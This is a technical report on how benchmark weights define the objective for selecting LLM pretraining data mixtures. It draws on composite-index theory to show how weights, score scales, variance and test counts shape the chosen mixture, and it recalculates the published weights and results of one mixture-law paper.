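# Weighting benchmarks to define a target for training data selection: how weights are justified and how they overfit

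## How a set of benchmarks becomes a target for choosing training data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers assemble that text from web pages, code repositories, academic papers, books and, increasingly, text written by other models, and they have to decide how much of each to use. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the breakdown for a coding model: 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic and code-related text, 25.2% web pages, 9.0% mathematics, 6.6% knowledge sources, and under 2% each for instructions, academic papers and books.

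Developers choose figures like these largely by looking at benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, scored by running the code. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of academic subjects. A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks whose scores a developer combines. Benchmarks are best known as a way to compare finished models, but a developer who uses them to choose training data is building the model around the tests that will later measure it.

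### Shares of sources and single documents

A data mixture is a list of shares, one for each source of text. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), defines it as a vector of non-negative numbers that sum to one, where each number is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source. Choosing the shares is hard because the total budget of tokens is fixed, so a larger share for code means a smaller share for something else. Developers also sort web pages by topic and treat each topic as a separate source.

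The other way to choose data is document by document. A web-scale corpus holds billions of documents, too many to measure each one's effect by training a model. Developers build a scoring program that takes little compute, often a simple text classifier, run it over the whole corpus and keep the highest-scoring documents. This method is more fine-grained than setting shares, which treats every document within a source as equally good. But its link to benchmark scores is looser, because the score is only a proxy for a document's effect on the model, which nobody measured. Chen and colleagues use "data selection" only for choosing single documents and call choosing shares "data mixing". This report uses "data selection" for both. Many developers combine the two. Poolside, for instance, ranks web pages by a composite quality score and separately optimises the share of web pages in the training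 text.

A developer can set shares with a simple rule, such as sampling every source in proportion to its size or giving every source the same share. The survey describes both rules as strong baselines that take almost no compute but often fall short of the best mixture. To find a better mixture, the developer needs a definition of "better", which the benchmark suite provides.

### The objective

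The usual definition is a weighted average of scores. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, write it as follows, if one leaves out their extra term for the size of the model:

A(r; w) = Σ_b w_b · Acc_b(r)

Here r is the data mixture, the list of shares. The letter b runs over the benchmarks in the suite. Acc_b(r) is the accuracy on benchmark b of a model that the developer has trained on mixture r, as a number between 0 and 1. The weight w_b is the multiplier for that benchmark; weights are non-negative and sum to one. The sign Σ_b is an instruction to add up the products over all benchmarks, and A, the result, is the objective: a single number for the whole suite. The developer then looks for the mixture that makes it as large as possible:

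r*(w) = the mixture r with the highest A(r; w)

The best mixture, r*(w), depends on the weights w. Suppose a suite has one mathematics benchmark and one Chinese benchmark. A model trained on mixture P has an accuracy of 0.60 on mathematics and 0.50 on Chinese, and a model trained on mixture Q has 0.52 and 0.56. With equal weights, P has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.54. With weights of 0.3 on mathematics and 0.7 on Chinese, the same accuracies put Q ahead, 0.548 to 0.53. Li and colleagues call the weights "user-specified" and supply four sets of them, one balanced and three that favour mathematics, code or knowledge.

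Earlier work on mixtures mostly aimed for a low validation loss rather than high benchmark accuracy. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on, and Li and colleagues moved to benchmarks because a lower loss does not always bring better scores. Bits per byte is a compromise between the two. It is a loss computed on the benchmark itself, equal to the number of bits the model needs for each byte of the correct answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, notes that small models perform at chance level on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, so their accuracies cannot separate a good mixture from a bad one, whereas bits per byte can still show progress. Lower is better on this measure, so the developer minimises the weighted average instead of maximising it, but the method is otherwise the same.

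The formula is hard to apply because a developer can find Acc_b(r) only by training a model on the mixture r and testing it. A full-size training run is far too expensive to repeat for hundreds of candidate mixtures.

### From weights to a mixture in three steps

Most methods get around this by using small models. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a three-step procedure, common to many published methods, that they refined while building the Olmo 3 models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this design is what statisticians call a mixture experiment, in which the ingredients must add up to a fixed total and the experimenter fits a surface to the measured responses.

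The developer first trains a "swarm" of proxy models, which are small models that stand in for the large one. Each proxy trains on a different mixture, drawn at random, usually near the natural proportions of the sources or near an existing recipe. The developer then tests each proxy on every benchmark in the suite, producing a table with one row per mixture and one column per benchmark. In the Olmix experiments, the proxies had 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 3 billion tokens, while the target models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

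Researchers disagree about how many proxies a developer needs. RegMix, an earlier method, used 512 for 17 sources. Chen and colleagues found that the number of proxies can grow linearly with the number of sources, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 54 for RegMix's 17. RegMix used more partly because its type of regression needs more data for a good fit. Poolside trained about 60 proxies for more than 50 groups of data, roughly one per group, but each had about half a billion parameters.

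This approach depends on the assumption that mixtures rank in the same order for small models as for large ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models, one small and one with a billion parameters, on identical mixtures. The rank correlation, where 1 means exactly the same order, was about 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for proxies with one million. This is reassuring for billion-parameter models but less so for much larger ones, because Li and colleagues found that the best mixture includes more knowledge data and less mathematics and code as models grow. They therefore trained models on eleven mixtures at each of six sizes, fitted a formula that includes size as a variable, and extrapolated it to a model with 55 billion parameters in total.

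The second step is to fit a regression, a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the shares in the mixture. The version that worked best in the Olmix comparison has the form

f_i(r) = c_i + exp(a_i1·r_1 + a_i2·r_2 + … + a_im·r_m)

where f_i is the predicted bits per byte on benchmark i, c_i is a floor that no mixture can get below, and each coefficient a_ij expresses how strongly source j affects that benchmark. A negative coefficient means that more of the source lowers the loss. Once the coefficients are in place, a prediction for an untried mixture takes a fraction of a second, and no training.

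The third step is to search for the mixture with the best predicted objective. Developers usually constrain this search. A mixture with 40% code is of little use if code makes up 5% of the available text and the training run is as long as the whole corpus, since the model would see every file eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore cap the number of repetitions. They also penalise mixtures that are far from the natural proportions. Without the penalty, the search found the mixture with the best predicted score, but billion-parameter models trained on it did worse than those trained on the mixture from the penalised search. Both the regression and the step from small models to large ones introduce errors, and an unconstrained search tends to select mixtures whose predicted scores are too high because of those errors.

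The weights can enter this procedure at the second step or the third. At the second step, a developer can use them to average the columns of the table, then fit one regression to the average. Changing the weights then requires a new fit. Alternatively, the developer can fit a separate regression for each benchmark and use the weights at the third step to combine the predictions. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, with equal weights on 52 tasks. Separate regressions predicted the scores of unseen mixtures better (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.87) and led to slightly better models, with an average of 0.765 bits per byte against 0.774.

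Neither arrangement requires new proxy models when the weights change. Li and colleagues fitted their formula once and put in the weights afterwards, so the same set of small training runs served all four of their objectives. Training the proxies takes most of the compute, and changing the weights takes little more than a calculation. A developer who has already trained a swarm of proxies can therefore check how much the recommended mixture would change under other weights.

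### Weights that nobody wrote down

Many developers choose training data without writing down an objective. They try a recipe, look at the benchmark results, and revise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, argues that this is still optimisation towards an unstated target, and proposes a method, benchmark-targeted ranking, that makes the target explicit. Its best example is the classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web dataset. The classifier favours web pages that resemble two collections of text, explanations from a Reddit forum and a set of instructions with answers called OpenHermes-2.5. The researchers who built it chose those collections by testing a series of hand-picked candidates against benchmarks, so the benchmarks influenced which pages were selected even though the classifier doesn't use them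 when it scores a page.

Mixtures called "human-designed" can have the same history. To get the one they used as a baseline, Li and colleagues tried many recipes on the full-size model and kept the best performer.

One can partly infer the hidden weights from the decisions. Suppose a developer accepts a new recipe that raises a coding benchmark by two points, lowers a commonsense benchmark by one, and changes nothing else. If the decision follows a weighted average, the commonsense benchmark must have less than twice the weight of the coding benchmark. Further decisions can narrow the range. But people who judge by eye are not always consistent, so a long series of decisions may fit no single set of weights. In that case, the objective changes between decisions, which makes it harder to defend than a bad set of fixed weights and much harder for others to check.

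The most common implicit weight is zero. A benchmark outside the suite contributes nothing to the objective, whatever the reason for excluding it, and neither does a skill that no benchmark measures, even if the developer cares about it. Benchmarks are excluded for different reasons. *Olmo 3* chose benchmarks that prioritize science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, which is a judgement about what matters. It also removed tests that were too noisy to guide decisions, and moved others out of the average because their noise would have dominated it, which is a judgement about measurement. It set a few other tests aside to look at only after release.

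Poolside's optimiser, AutoMixer, maximises a weighted sum of predicted scores over groups of capabilities, as in the formula above. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Poolside compared the optimised mixture with its earlier hand-made one. Scores on the targeted tests rose, by 43% in relative terms on a version of HumanEval and by 41% on GSM8K. Scores on four commonsense-oriented tests outside the target fell, by 6.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and by between 0.9% and 1.4% on the other three. Poolside calls the losses unsurprising "given the optimization objectives we chose", and they may well be acceptable for a company that sells coding models.

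A benchmark with zero weight can still improve. In the same experiment, three coding tests excluded from the optimisation also improved, by 16% to 39%, presumably because much the same training data helps with them as with the coding tests that were included. An excluded test's score depends on the data chosen for the targeted tests, and the optimiser does not correct for a decline.

The formula computes a mixture from a given set of weights. It does not show how to justify one set of weights over another, even though a modest change in them can lead to a different model. Nor does it show whether a mixture that maximises the weighted average makes a model more capable in general or mainly better at the tests in the suite.

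## What a benchmark weight controls and what it does not

In a weighted average, the weights of two tests determine how large a loss on one the developer will accept in return for a gain on the other. A test with a weight of 0.4 does not necessarily matter twice as much as a test with a weight of 0.2, because a test's effect on the choice of data also depends on the scale of its scores, how widely those scores vary between mixtures, and how many similar tests the suite contains.

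Economists and statisticians worked out much of what weights control by studying composite indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines indicators of life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. Their results carry over to data selection, with data mixtures in place of countries and benchmarks in place of indicators.

### Weights as exchange rates

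Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, survey eight ways to set weights, some based on data and others on value judgements. Before comparing them, they work out what a weight means, using the marginal rate of substitution. This is the amount of one thing that a person can give up for one more unit of another while the index stays the same. For a weighted average of scores on a common scale, it is simply the ratio of the weights:

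points on test 2 that offset one point on test 1 = w_1 / w_2

In the earlier example, mixture Q scored 8 points lower than mixture P on mathematics and 6 points higher on Chinese. With equal weights, P ranks higher because Q's gain is smaller than its loss. With weights of 0.3 on mathematics and 0.7 on Chinese, each point gained on Chinese offsets 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points lost on mathematics. Q's 6-point gain can then offset a 14-point loss, so Q ranks higher.

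This rate is the same at every level of score. A rise from 10% to 11% on a test counts exactly as much as a rise from 94% to 95%, and no score is so low that gains elsewhere cannot make up for it. Decancq and Lugo's general formula shows how special this case is:

rate = (w_1 / w_2) · (I_1′ / I_2′) · (I_2 / I_1)^(1−β)

I_1 and I_2 are the two scores after any rescaling. The slopes I_1′ and I_2′ are how much each rescaled score changes when the raw score rises by one unit. The number β sets the type of average. For the ordinary weighted average, β = 1 and the last factor equals one, so the rate equals the ratio of the weights only if the two slopes are equal.

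The slopes can matter a great deal. The version of the Human Development Index that Decancq and Lugo examined used the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raised the index less in a rich country than in a poor one. Although the weights were the same in every country, an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

The last factor matters when a developer uses another type of average. A harmonic mean has β = −1, so the ratio of the scores is squared and very low scores dominate. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) documents an extreme case in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of how much coding agents can speed up programs. The benchmark takes a harmonic mean over 498 tasks, which gives each task a nominal weight of 0.2%. In the results for Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a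 score near zero carried 33.6% of the total weight. Across the submissions in the study, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8%.

### Rescaling the scores changes the rate

A model that guesses on a test with four options gets about 25% right. Some developers therefore report accuracy above chance: they subtract the chance level and stretch the rest to run from 0 to 1. For four options, the formula is

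rescaled score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Subtracting 0.25 doesn't affect the choice of mixture, because it lowers every mixture's score by the same amount. Dividing by 0.75 does affect it, by making one raw point count as 1.33 points. One raw point counts as 2 on WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, and as about 1 on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number and the chance level is close to zero. If a developer gives WinoGrande and GSM8K equal weights and then switches from raw accuracy to accuracy above chance, a raw point on WinoGrande counts twice as much as one on GSM8K, which is equivalent to weighting their raw accuracies 2/3 and 1/3.

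The argument for rescaling is that a two-option test such as WinoGrande has a useful range of only 50% to 100%, so ten raw points cover a fifth of it. But rescaling also doubles the random error in the WinoGrande score, so neither scale is neutral. Equal weights don't fully specify an objective, because they can mean different trade-offs on different scales.

Weights chosen by thinking about accuracy points imply unintended trade-offs between tests when they are applied to bits per byte, the loss measure that small proxy models require. Suppose that a drop of 0.1 bits per byte goes with a rise of one accuracy point on one test and five points on another. Equal weights on the losses then make one point on the first test worth five on the second. These rates also shift as models improve, because accuracy does not change linearly with loss.

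### Effective influence

A weight can set the intended exchange rate between scores even if the test has almost no effect on which mixture scores highest. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured the influence of individual indicators on well-known indices. Their measure is the fraction by which the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if an indicator could be held fixed. If the indicator and the index are linearly related, this equals the squared correlation between them.

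In the paper's opening example, a university dean rates faculty members on publications, teaching and administrative work. She wants the three to count equally, so she gives each a weight of 1/3. Suppose first that the three scores are uncorrelated, but that publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. The variance of the average is then (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. The squared correlation with the average is 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. (The paper gives 1/63 for the others, which is an error because the three figures must add up to one when the indicators are uncorrelated.) Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching, although the weights are equal.

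The dean can correct this by standardising, which means dividing each score by its standard deviation. Suppose she does this, but teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7 with each other and uncorrelated with publications. The squared correlation with the average is then 1/4.4, or 0.23, for publications and 1.7²/4.4, or 0.66, for each of the other two. People who do well in teaching tend to do well in administration too, so the average largely reflects what those two have in common. Paruolo and colleagues write that a faculty member could fairly complain that teaching now counts nearly three times as much as publications.

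In both versions of the example, the exchange rate is one to one on whichever scale the dean is using, so any candidate can make up for a lost point of teaching with a gained point of publications. The versions differ in how much the candidates' scores vary and whether their teaching and publication scores are correlated.

A benchmark on which every candidate data mixture scores between 70% and 71% will rarely determine which one is selected, while a benchmark with scores from 20% to 50% often will. *What Comes Next?* (2026) reports a similar difference in influence between the components of its leaderboard, which ranks systems that continue stories in several media. The total is an equally weighted mean of seven components, so each has a nominal weight of 14.3%. The four components scored by judges accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the total, although their combined nominal weight is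 57%. BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, accounted for 1.6%, and removing it moved no system by more than two places.

Standardising would even out the variances, but the number of points on one test that offset a one-point loss on another would then depend on which mixtures the developer happened to try, and a new batch of proxy models would change it. Standardising also enlarges small differences whether or not they are real. If mixtures hardly affect a test, most of the variation in its scores may be noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives that noise the same influence as a real difference on another test.

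In an equal-weight average, benchmarks with fewer questions tend to contribute more noise. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) derives each benchmark's contribution to the sampling variance of the average as Var_b / (G²·n_b), where G is the number of benchmarks, n_b is the number of questions in benchmark b, and Var_b is the variance of the score on a single question. If two benchmarks have the same variance per question and one has a tenth as many questions, the smaller one contributes ten times as much sampling variance. Part of a small benchmark's influence on the choice of data therefore comes from sampling noise.

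### Why intended importance is often out of reach

If equal weights don't give equal influence, the dean could look for weights that do. In the example with the correlation of 0.7, those weights are 46% for publications and 27% for each of the other two. Paruolo and colleagues derived a general solution to this inverse problem, using squared linear correlations. Exactly one set of weights adds up to one and produces the intended ratios of influence, but some of those weights may be negative. In that case, no set of non-negative weights produces the intended ratios.

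An example with two indicators shows why. Suppose that both have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.7, and that the dean wants the second to have a quarter of the influence of the first. If she gives the second a weight of zero, the index is identical to the first indicator, but its squared correlation with the second is still 0.49. The second therefore has about half the influence of the first even though it isn't in the index. To reduce that to a quarter, she would have to give the second a negative weight.

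Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give the components of five indices their stated importance. For four of the indices (two university rankings, the 2009 Human Development Index and an index of African governance), the solution required negative weights. A language model developer who says that reasoning counts for 40% and knowledge for 20% can always set those percentages as exchange rates between scores, but making them match each component's influence may be impossible, as it was for those four indices.

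Exchange rates are the better thing to justify, because each is a trade-off that someone can accept or reject. Effective influence is better for diagnosing whether the weights make any practical difference. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%. The indicators had correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with each other, and all four were about equally influential, which led Paruolo and colleagues to call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, contained negative correlations, as low as −0.62. Two of its components had the same weight of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, and fixing the other less than a tenth.

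Mixtures are often closer to the second case. Finished models from different developers vary in size and quality, so a better model tends to score higher on everything. Proxy models, by contrast, are all the same size and train on the same number of tokens, so a larger share of one source means fewer tokens from the others. The resulting trade-off appeared in Poolside's experiment, where coding and arithmetic scores rose and commonsense scores fell.

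### From weights to shares of data

A small model of that trade-off shows how far the shares of data can be from the weights. Suppose that there are two sources and two benchmarks, and that each source helps only one benchmark. A share r of the training data goes to the first source and 1 − r to the second. Scores rise with the square root of the share, so each additional unit of data helps less than the one before. With equal weights, the developer maximises

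a·√r + b·√(1−r)

where a and b express how strongly each benchmark responds to its data. At the best point, a small shift of data from one source to the other leaves the total unchanged, which requires a/√r = b/√(1−r). Squaring both sides and solving for r gives

r = a² / (a² + b²)

If the first benchmark is three times as responsive, so that a = 3b, then with equal weights r = 9/10, and 90% of the data comes from the first source.

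With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, an even split of the data gives scores of 42.4% and 14.1%. The optimum gives 56.9% and 6.3%. The first benchmark gains 14.5 points and the second loses 7.8, which is more than half of its score. The developer's weights value a point on either benchmark equally, so this is a good trade and the search has worked correctly. If the developer finds the result unacceptable, the weights did not express the tradeoff they intended.

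General weights w_1 and w_2 simply multiply a and b:

r = (w_1·a)² / ((w_1·a)² + (w_2·b)²)

To get an even split with a = 3b, the developer needs weights of 1/4 and 3/4. If the two benchmarks are equally responsive, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give shares of 80% and 20%, because the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Rescaling a benchmark's scores has the same effect as changing its weight. Suppose a = 3b and the weights are equal. If the developer multiplies the second benchmark's scores by three, perhaps because a small model can answer only a third of its questions, the first benchmark's optimal share falls from 90% to 50%.

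The 90% figure assumes that scores rise with the square root of the share. If they rose with the logarithm of the share, the same threefold difference would give the first source 75% of the data, and if they rose in a straight line, it would get everything. In all three cases, at equal weights, more data goes to the benchmark whose score is easier to raise.

The regression in Olmix, which predicts bits per byte, has the same property. In its formula, a small increase in the share of source j changes the objective in proportion to

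Σ_i w_i · a_ij · (f_i − c_i)

before one counts the effect of shrinking the other sources. Here w_i is the weight of task i, a_ij is the source's fitted effect on it, and f_i − c_i is the distance of the predicted loss from its floor. The developer sets only the first factor. A task with a high weight has little effect on the mixture if no source helps with it, or if its loss is already near the floor.

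### Weights set by counting

Many suites use a plain average with no explicit weights, so the number of entries in each group determines its weight. In Olmix, Chen and colleagues average bits per byte over what they describe as 52 tasks, counting most subtasks as separate tasks. Their list has 7 entries for mathematics, all subjects within one benchmark, Minerva MATH. It has 19 for code and 25 for question answering, a group that also includes general language tests. These add up to 51, and one missing task would change each group's share of the average by less than two percentage points.

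Of the 19 code entries, 18 are versions of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. *Olmo 3* introduced 17 of them by translating the original into other programming languages. The 18 versions make up 35% of the 51-entry objective, and HumanEval makes up 2%. Chen and colleagues made an exception for MMLU and entered it as four averages over groups of subjects, which gives it 8%. It would have far more under the rule they applied to MBPP. The table shows how other ways of counting the same tests would change the weights.

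| Way of counting | Entries | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Olmix | 51 | 13.7% | 37.3% | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Each of the 58 listed MMLU subjects separately | 105 | 6.7% | 18.1% | 75.2% | 55.2% |
| Each named benchmark once | 20 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Three groups with equal weight, Olmix entries within each | 51 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.3% |

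The weight of code ranges from 15% to 37% even though the tests are the same. The number of tasks in each group also determines how much improvement in one group offsets a decline in another. In Olmix, a drop of 0.01 in the average loss on code offsets a rise of about 0.027 in the average loss on mathematics, because there are 19 code tasks and 7 mathematics tasks. Chen and colleagues kept these proportions even when they fitted one regression per group, by weighting each group by its number of tasks.

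In the mixture this objective produced, the influence of a benchmark group did not match its weight. Compared with the natural proportions of the sources, the share of Stack-Edu, a collection of code, rose from 2.2% to 18.7%. The share of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, rose 25-fold, from 0.5% to 13.6%, although mathematics had the smallest weight of the three groups. FineMath and the Python files both reached the cap of four repetitions, so a higher weight on mathematics could not have added any more FineMath text.

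The weights have even less influence on the shares of smaller sources. Rust is one of the 17 languages in the translated tests, yet its share fell from 0.02% to almost nothing. A variant of the method that has the same objective but needs less compute gave Rust about 500 times as much. Presumably other code helps with the Rust test nearly as much as Rust code does, so the two mixtures score almost the same on the objective.

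Separate benchmarks can duplicate each other too. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed a ranking based on six benchmarks, two of which, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. An equal-weight average effectively double-counts what they share. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall ranking similar, but the leading model dropped to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Choosing which benchmarks to include affected the ranking more than choosing their weights did, although leaving a benchmark out is equivalent to setting its weight to zero.

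Having more metrics of one kind does not always affect the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. A language model scores six of them, so those six hold 67% of the weight. When the researchers gave half the weight to these six and half to the three computed metrics, the ranking of 13 models hardly changed and the top three stayed the same. As with the Human Development Index, weights have little effect when the components rank the candidates in much the same order.

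Where duplication does matter, a developer can keep all the tests and make the related ones share a weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does this, using descriptions of the benchmarks to judge which are related. Its rationale is that related tests still reduce noise by adding measurements, but their combined influence needs a limit. In Olmix, each of the 18 versions of MBPP could have 1/18 of the weight of an ordinary task. That would probably be too little, because a Haskell test can reveal a lack of Haskell data that the Python test would miss. To decide how much to reduce the weights of two related tests, a developer can check whether the same mixture changes move both scores in the swarm of proxy models. High correlations across finished models are weaker evidence, because both scores can rise as models get larger even if the tests respond to different data.

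## One published set of weights, recalculated

Li and colleagues published all the weights in their objective and the scores of five mixtures on every benchmark in the suite. Anyone can therefore recompute the averages with other weights and see which benchmarks determined the result.

Their paper is about predicting the best data mixture for a large model from small training runs. The method takes the weights as an input, and the paper explains them in one paragraph of an appendix. A badly justified weight is not a flaw in the method, but it limits what one can conclude from the final averages.

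### How CAMEL predicts a mixture

The method, CAMEL, treats training as the division of a limited capacity among different types of text. Its central formula gives the loss on validation text as

L(r, M) = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i(r)^α_i · M^β_i)

Here M is the model size, and s_i(r) is the amount of text of type i in the mixture r. Each type is a blend of sources, estimated from the data, and five types gave the lowest prediction error. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Because each type has its own exponents, α_i and β_i, the best mixture changes as the model grows. The formula is an approximation, and its derivation assumes that the mixture stays near a reference mixture and that the types respond to extra capacity at similar rates.

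A second formula predicts benchmark accuracy from the losses on more than 200 validation sets. For each benchmark, it combines the losses into one number and passes that number through an S-shaped curve. With both formulas, a developer can enter a mixture and a model size, get seven predicted accuracies, and weight them.

The training text came from five sources: English, Chinese, code, mathematics, and "knowledge", which means textbooks and other reference material. At each model size, the researchers first trained a model in the ordinary way, then varied the mixture during a final stage of 20 billion tokens. They tried eleven mixtures: a human-designed reference and ten variants, each with one source raised or lowered by 20%. The objective was therefore used to choose data for the final stage only.

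The test model had 55 billion parameters, with 1.2 billion active for any one token. Both figures are about eight times those of the largest model used for fitting. Li and colleagues compared CAMEL's mixture with four others: the human-designed mixture, one from a method that optimises on small models and ignores model size, and two from earlier mixture laws, which the paper calls DML and SODM. SODM, the method from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predicts loss from the model's size, the number of training tokens and the mixture.

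CAMEL had the highest weighted average, 0.532, against 0.526 for SODM, 0.519 for DML, 0.514 for the size-agnostic method and 0.496 for the human-designed mixture. It also came first on three specialised objectives and needed about half the compute of the earlier methods. But CAMEL did more of its small runs at the smallest and largest sizes, while the other methods spread theirs evenly, so the comparison tests two things at once.

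### The weights and the reasons for them

The seven benchmarks include BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. MATH is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Balanced | Math | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| BBH | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
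| GSM8K | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| HumanEval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| C-Eval | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

For its Balanced weights, the paper weights C-Eval and ARC-Challenge equally for "cross-lingual balance", because they represent factual and linguistic understanding in Chinese and English. It gives MMLU and BBH "slightly higher weights" because they are broad. GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval share the remaining weight. For the specialised objectives, the paper explains only that each one emphasises its own domain.

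The two languages are balanced only within that pair of tests. The other five tests are also in English, counting HumanEval, which describes its Python exercises in English. English tests therefore have 0.90 of the total weight and the Chinese test has 0.10. A mixture that gains one point on every English test can lose nine points on C-Eval and keep the same weighted score. The Balanced objective is far from giving each language equal weight, though that is only one of several things balance could mean.

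The two tests are also poorly matched. AI2 (2018), which released ARC, says the questions come from grade-school science exams and the Challenge part contains only those that two simple algorithms both got wrong. C-Eval covers 52 subjects, from middle school to professional qualifications such as medicine and law. Huang, Bai and colleagues (*C-EVAL*, 2023) chose a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, and they collected Chinese exams instead of translating English ones because they wanted to test knowledge of Chinese culture, history and law. MMLU is the closer English counterpart to C-Eval, and it has twice C-Eval's weight.

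BBH's weight of 0.15 is higher than the 0.10 of ARC-Challenge and C-Eval, so the second reason is true in that sense. But GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval are narrow tests and also have a weight of 0.15, so breadth can't explain BBH's weight.

Some of the specialised weights are harder to follow. In the Code objective, the two mathematics tests have a combined weight of 0.30, while the only code test has 0.25. C-Eval's weight also rises there from 0.10 to 0.15, for no stated reason, while MMLU's falls by half. The objectives are still useful for comparing prediction methods, since every method was tested on the same ones. But a developer who used these weights to build a coding model would be relying on choices that nobody has justified.

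### Which tests decided the ranking

The paper describes the Balanced weights as avoiding "overemphasis on any single benchmark". This fairly describes the weights themselves, which range only from 0.10 to 0.20. It fits the results less well, because a benchmark's influence on the average also depends on how much its scores differ between mixtures. Multiplying each benchmark's weight by its range of scores across the five mixtures gives a rough measure of how far it could move the average.

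| Benchmark | Weight | Lowest to highest score | Weight × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.15 | 0.353 to 0.451 | 0.0147 |
| MATH | 0.15 | 0.325 to 0.399 | 0.0111 |
| GSM8K | 0.15 | 0.652 to 0.705 | 0.0080 |
| BBH | 0.15 | 0.429 to 0.455 | 0.0039 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.566 to 0.579 | 0.0026 |
| C-Eval | 0.10 | 0.627 to 0.653 | 0.0026 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.10 | 0.529 to 0.553 | 0.0024 |

MMLU has the largest weight but almost the smallest effect on the average. HumanEval could move the average more than five times as far as MMLU. Multiplying each test's weight by its covariance with the average gives its contribution to the average's variance. The two mathematics tests and HumanEval together have 45% of the weight but account for 81% of the variance, while MMLU accounts for 0.3%. SODM came second overall with the lowest MMLU score of the five mixtures. Five mixtures are a small sample,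 and others would give different percentages, but the gap between MMLU and HumanEval is too wide to depend much on the choice of measure.

The lead over SODM shows the same thing in more detail. Recomputed from the published scores, CAMEL's average is 0.5317 and SODM's is 0.5268 (the paper prints 0.526, presumably because of rounding), so the margin is about 0.005. It breaks down as follows:

| Benchmark | CAMEL minus SODM | Contribution to the margin |
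|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +0.030 | +0.0045 |
| C-Eval | +0.025 | +0.0025 |
| MMLU | +0.011 | +0.0022 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.012 | +0.0012 |
| BBH | +0.002 | +0.0003 |
| GSM8K | −0.012 | −0.0018 |
| MATH | −0.027 | −0.0041 |

HumanEval contributes 0.0045 to CAMEL's lead, and the contributions of the other six tests nearly cancel out. CAMEL's advantage is not limited to code, since it leads on five of the seven tests and removing its gain on C-Eval would also halve the margin. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two scores correspond to about 74 and 69 solved, so about five short Python exercises account for nearly the whole lead. Under the Balanced weights, one HumanEval problem counts as much as 64 MMLU questions.

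### How much of the margin could be chance

A model that solves five more problems out of 164 may not be better at programming. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error then measures how far a score would typically move if someone drew a new sample. For a test whose n questions are each marked right or wrong, with an accuracy of s, it is

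SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

This matters only if the developer cares about the skill behind the questions, as most do. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that someone who cared only about those 164 exercises could take the five extra solutions at face value.

With unequal weights, the earlier formula for the sampling variance of a plain average becomes

SE² = Σ_b w_b² · s_b(1 − s_b) / n_b

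The calculation needs the number of questions in each test. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists six of the seven: 14,042 for MMLU, 6,511 for BBH, 5,000 for MATH, 1,319 for GSM8K, 1,165 for ARC-Challenge and 164 for HumanEval. C-Eval has 1,346 validation questions with public answers and 12,342 test questions with private ones. The estimate here assumes the C-Eval validation set, full versions of the other tests, one answer per question, and independent questions.

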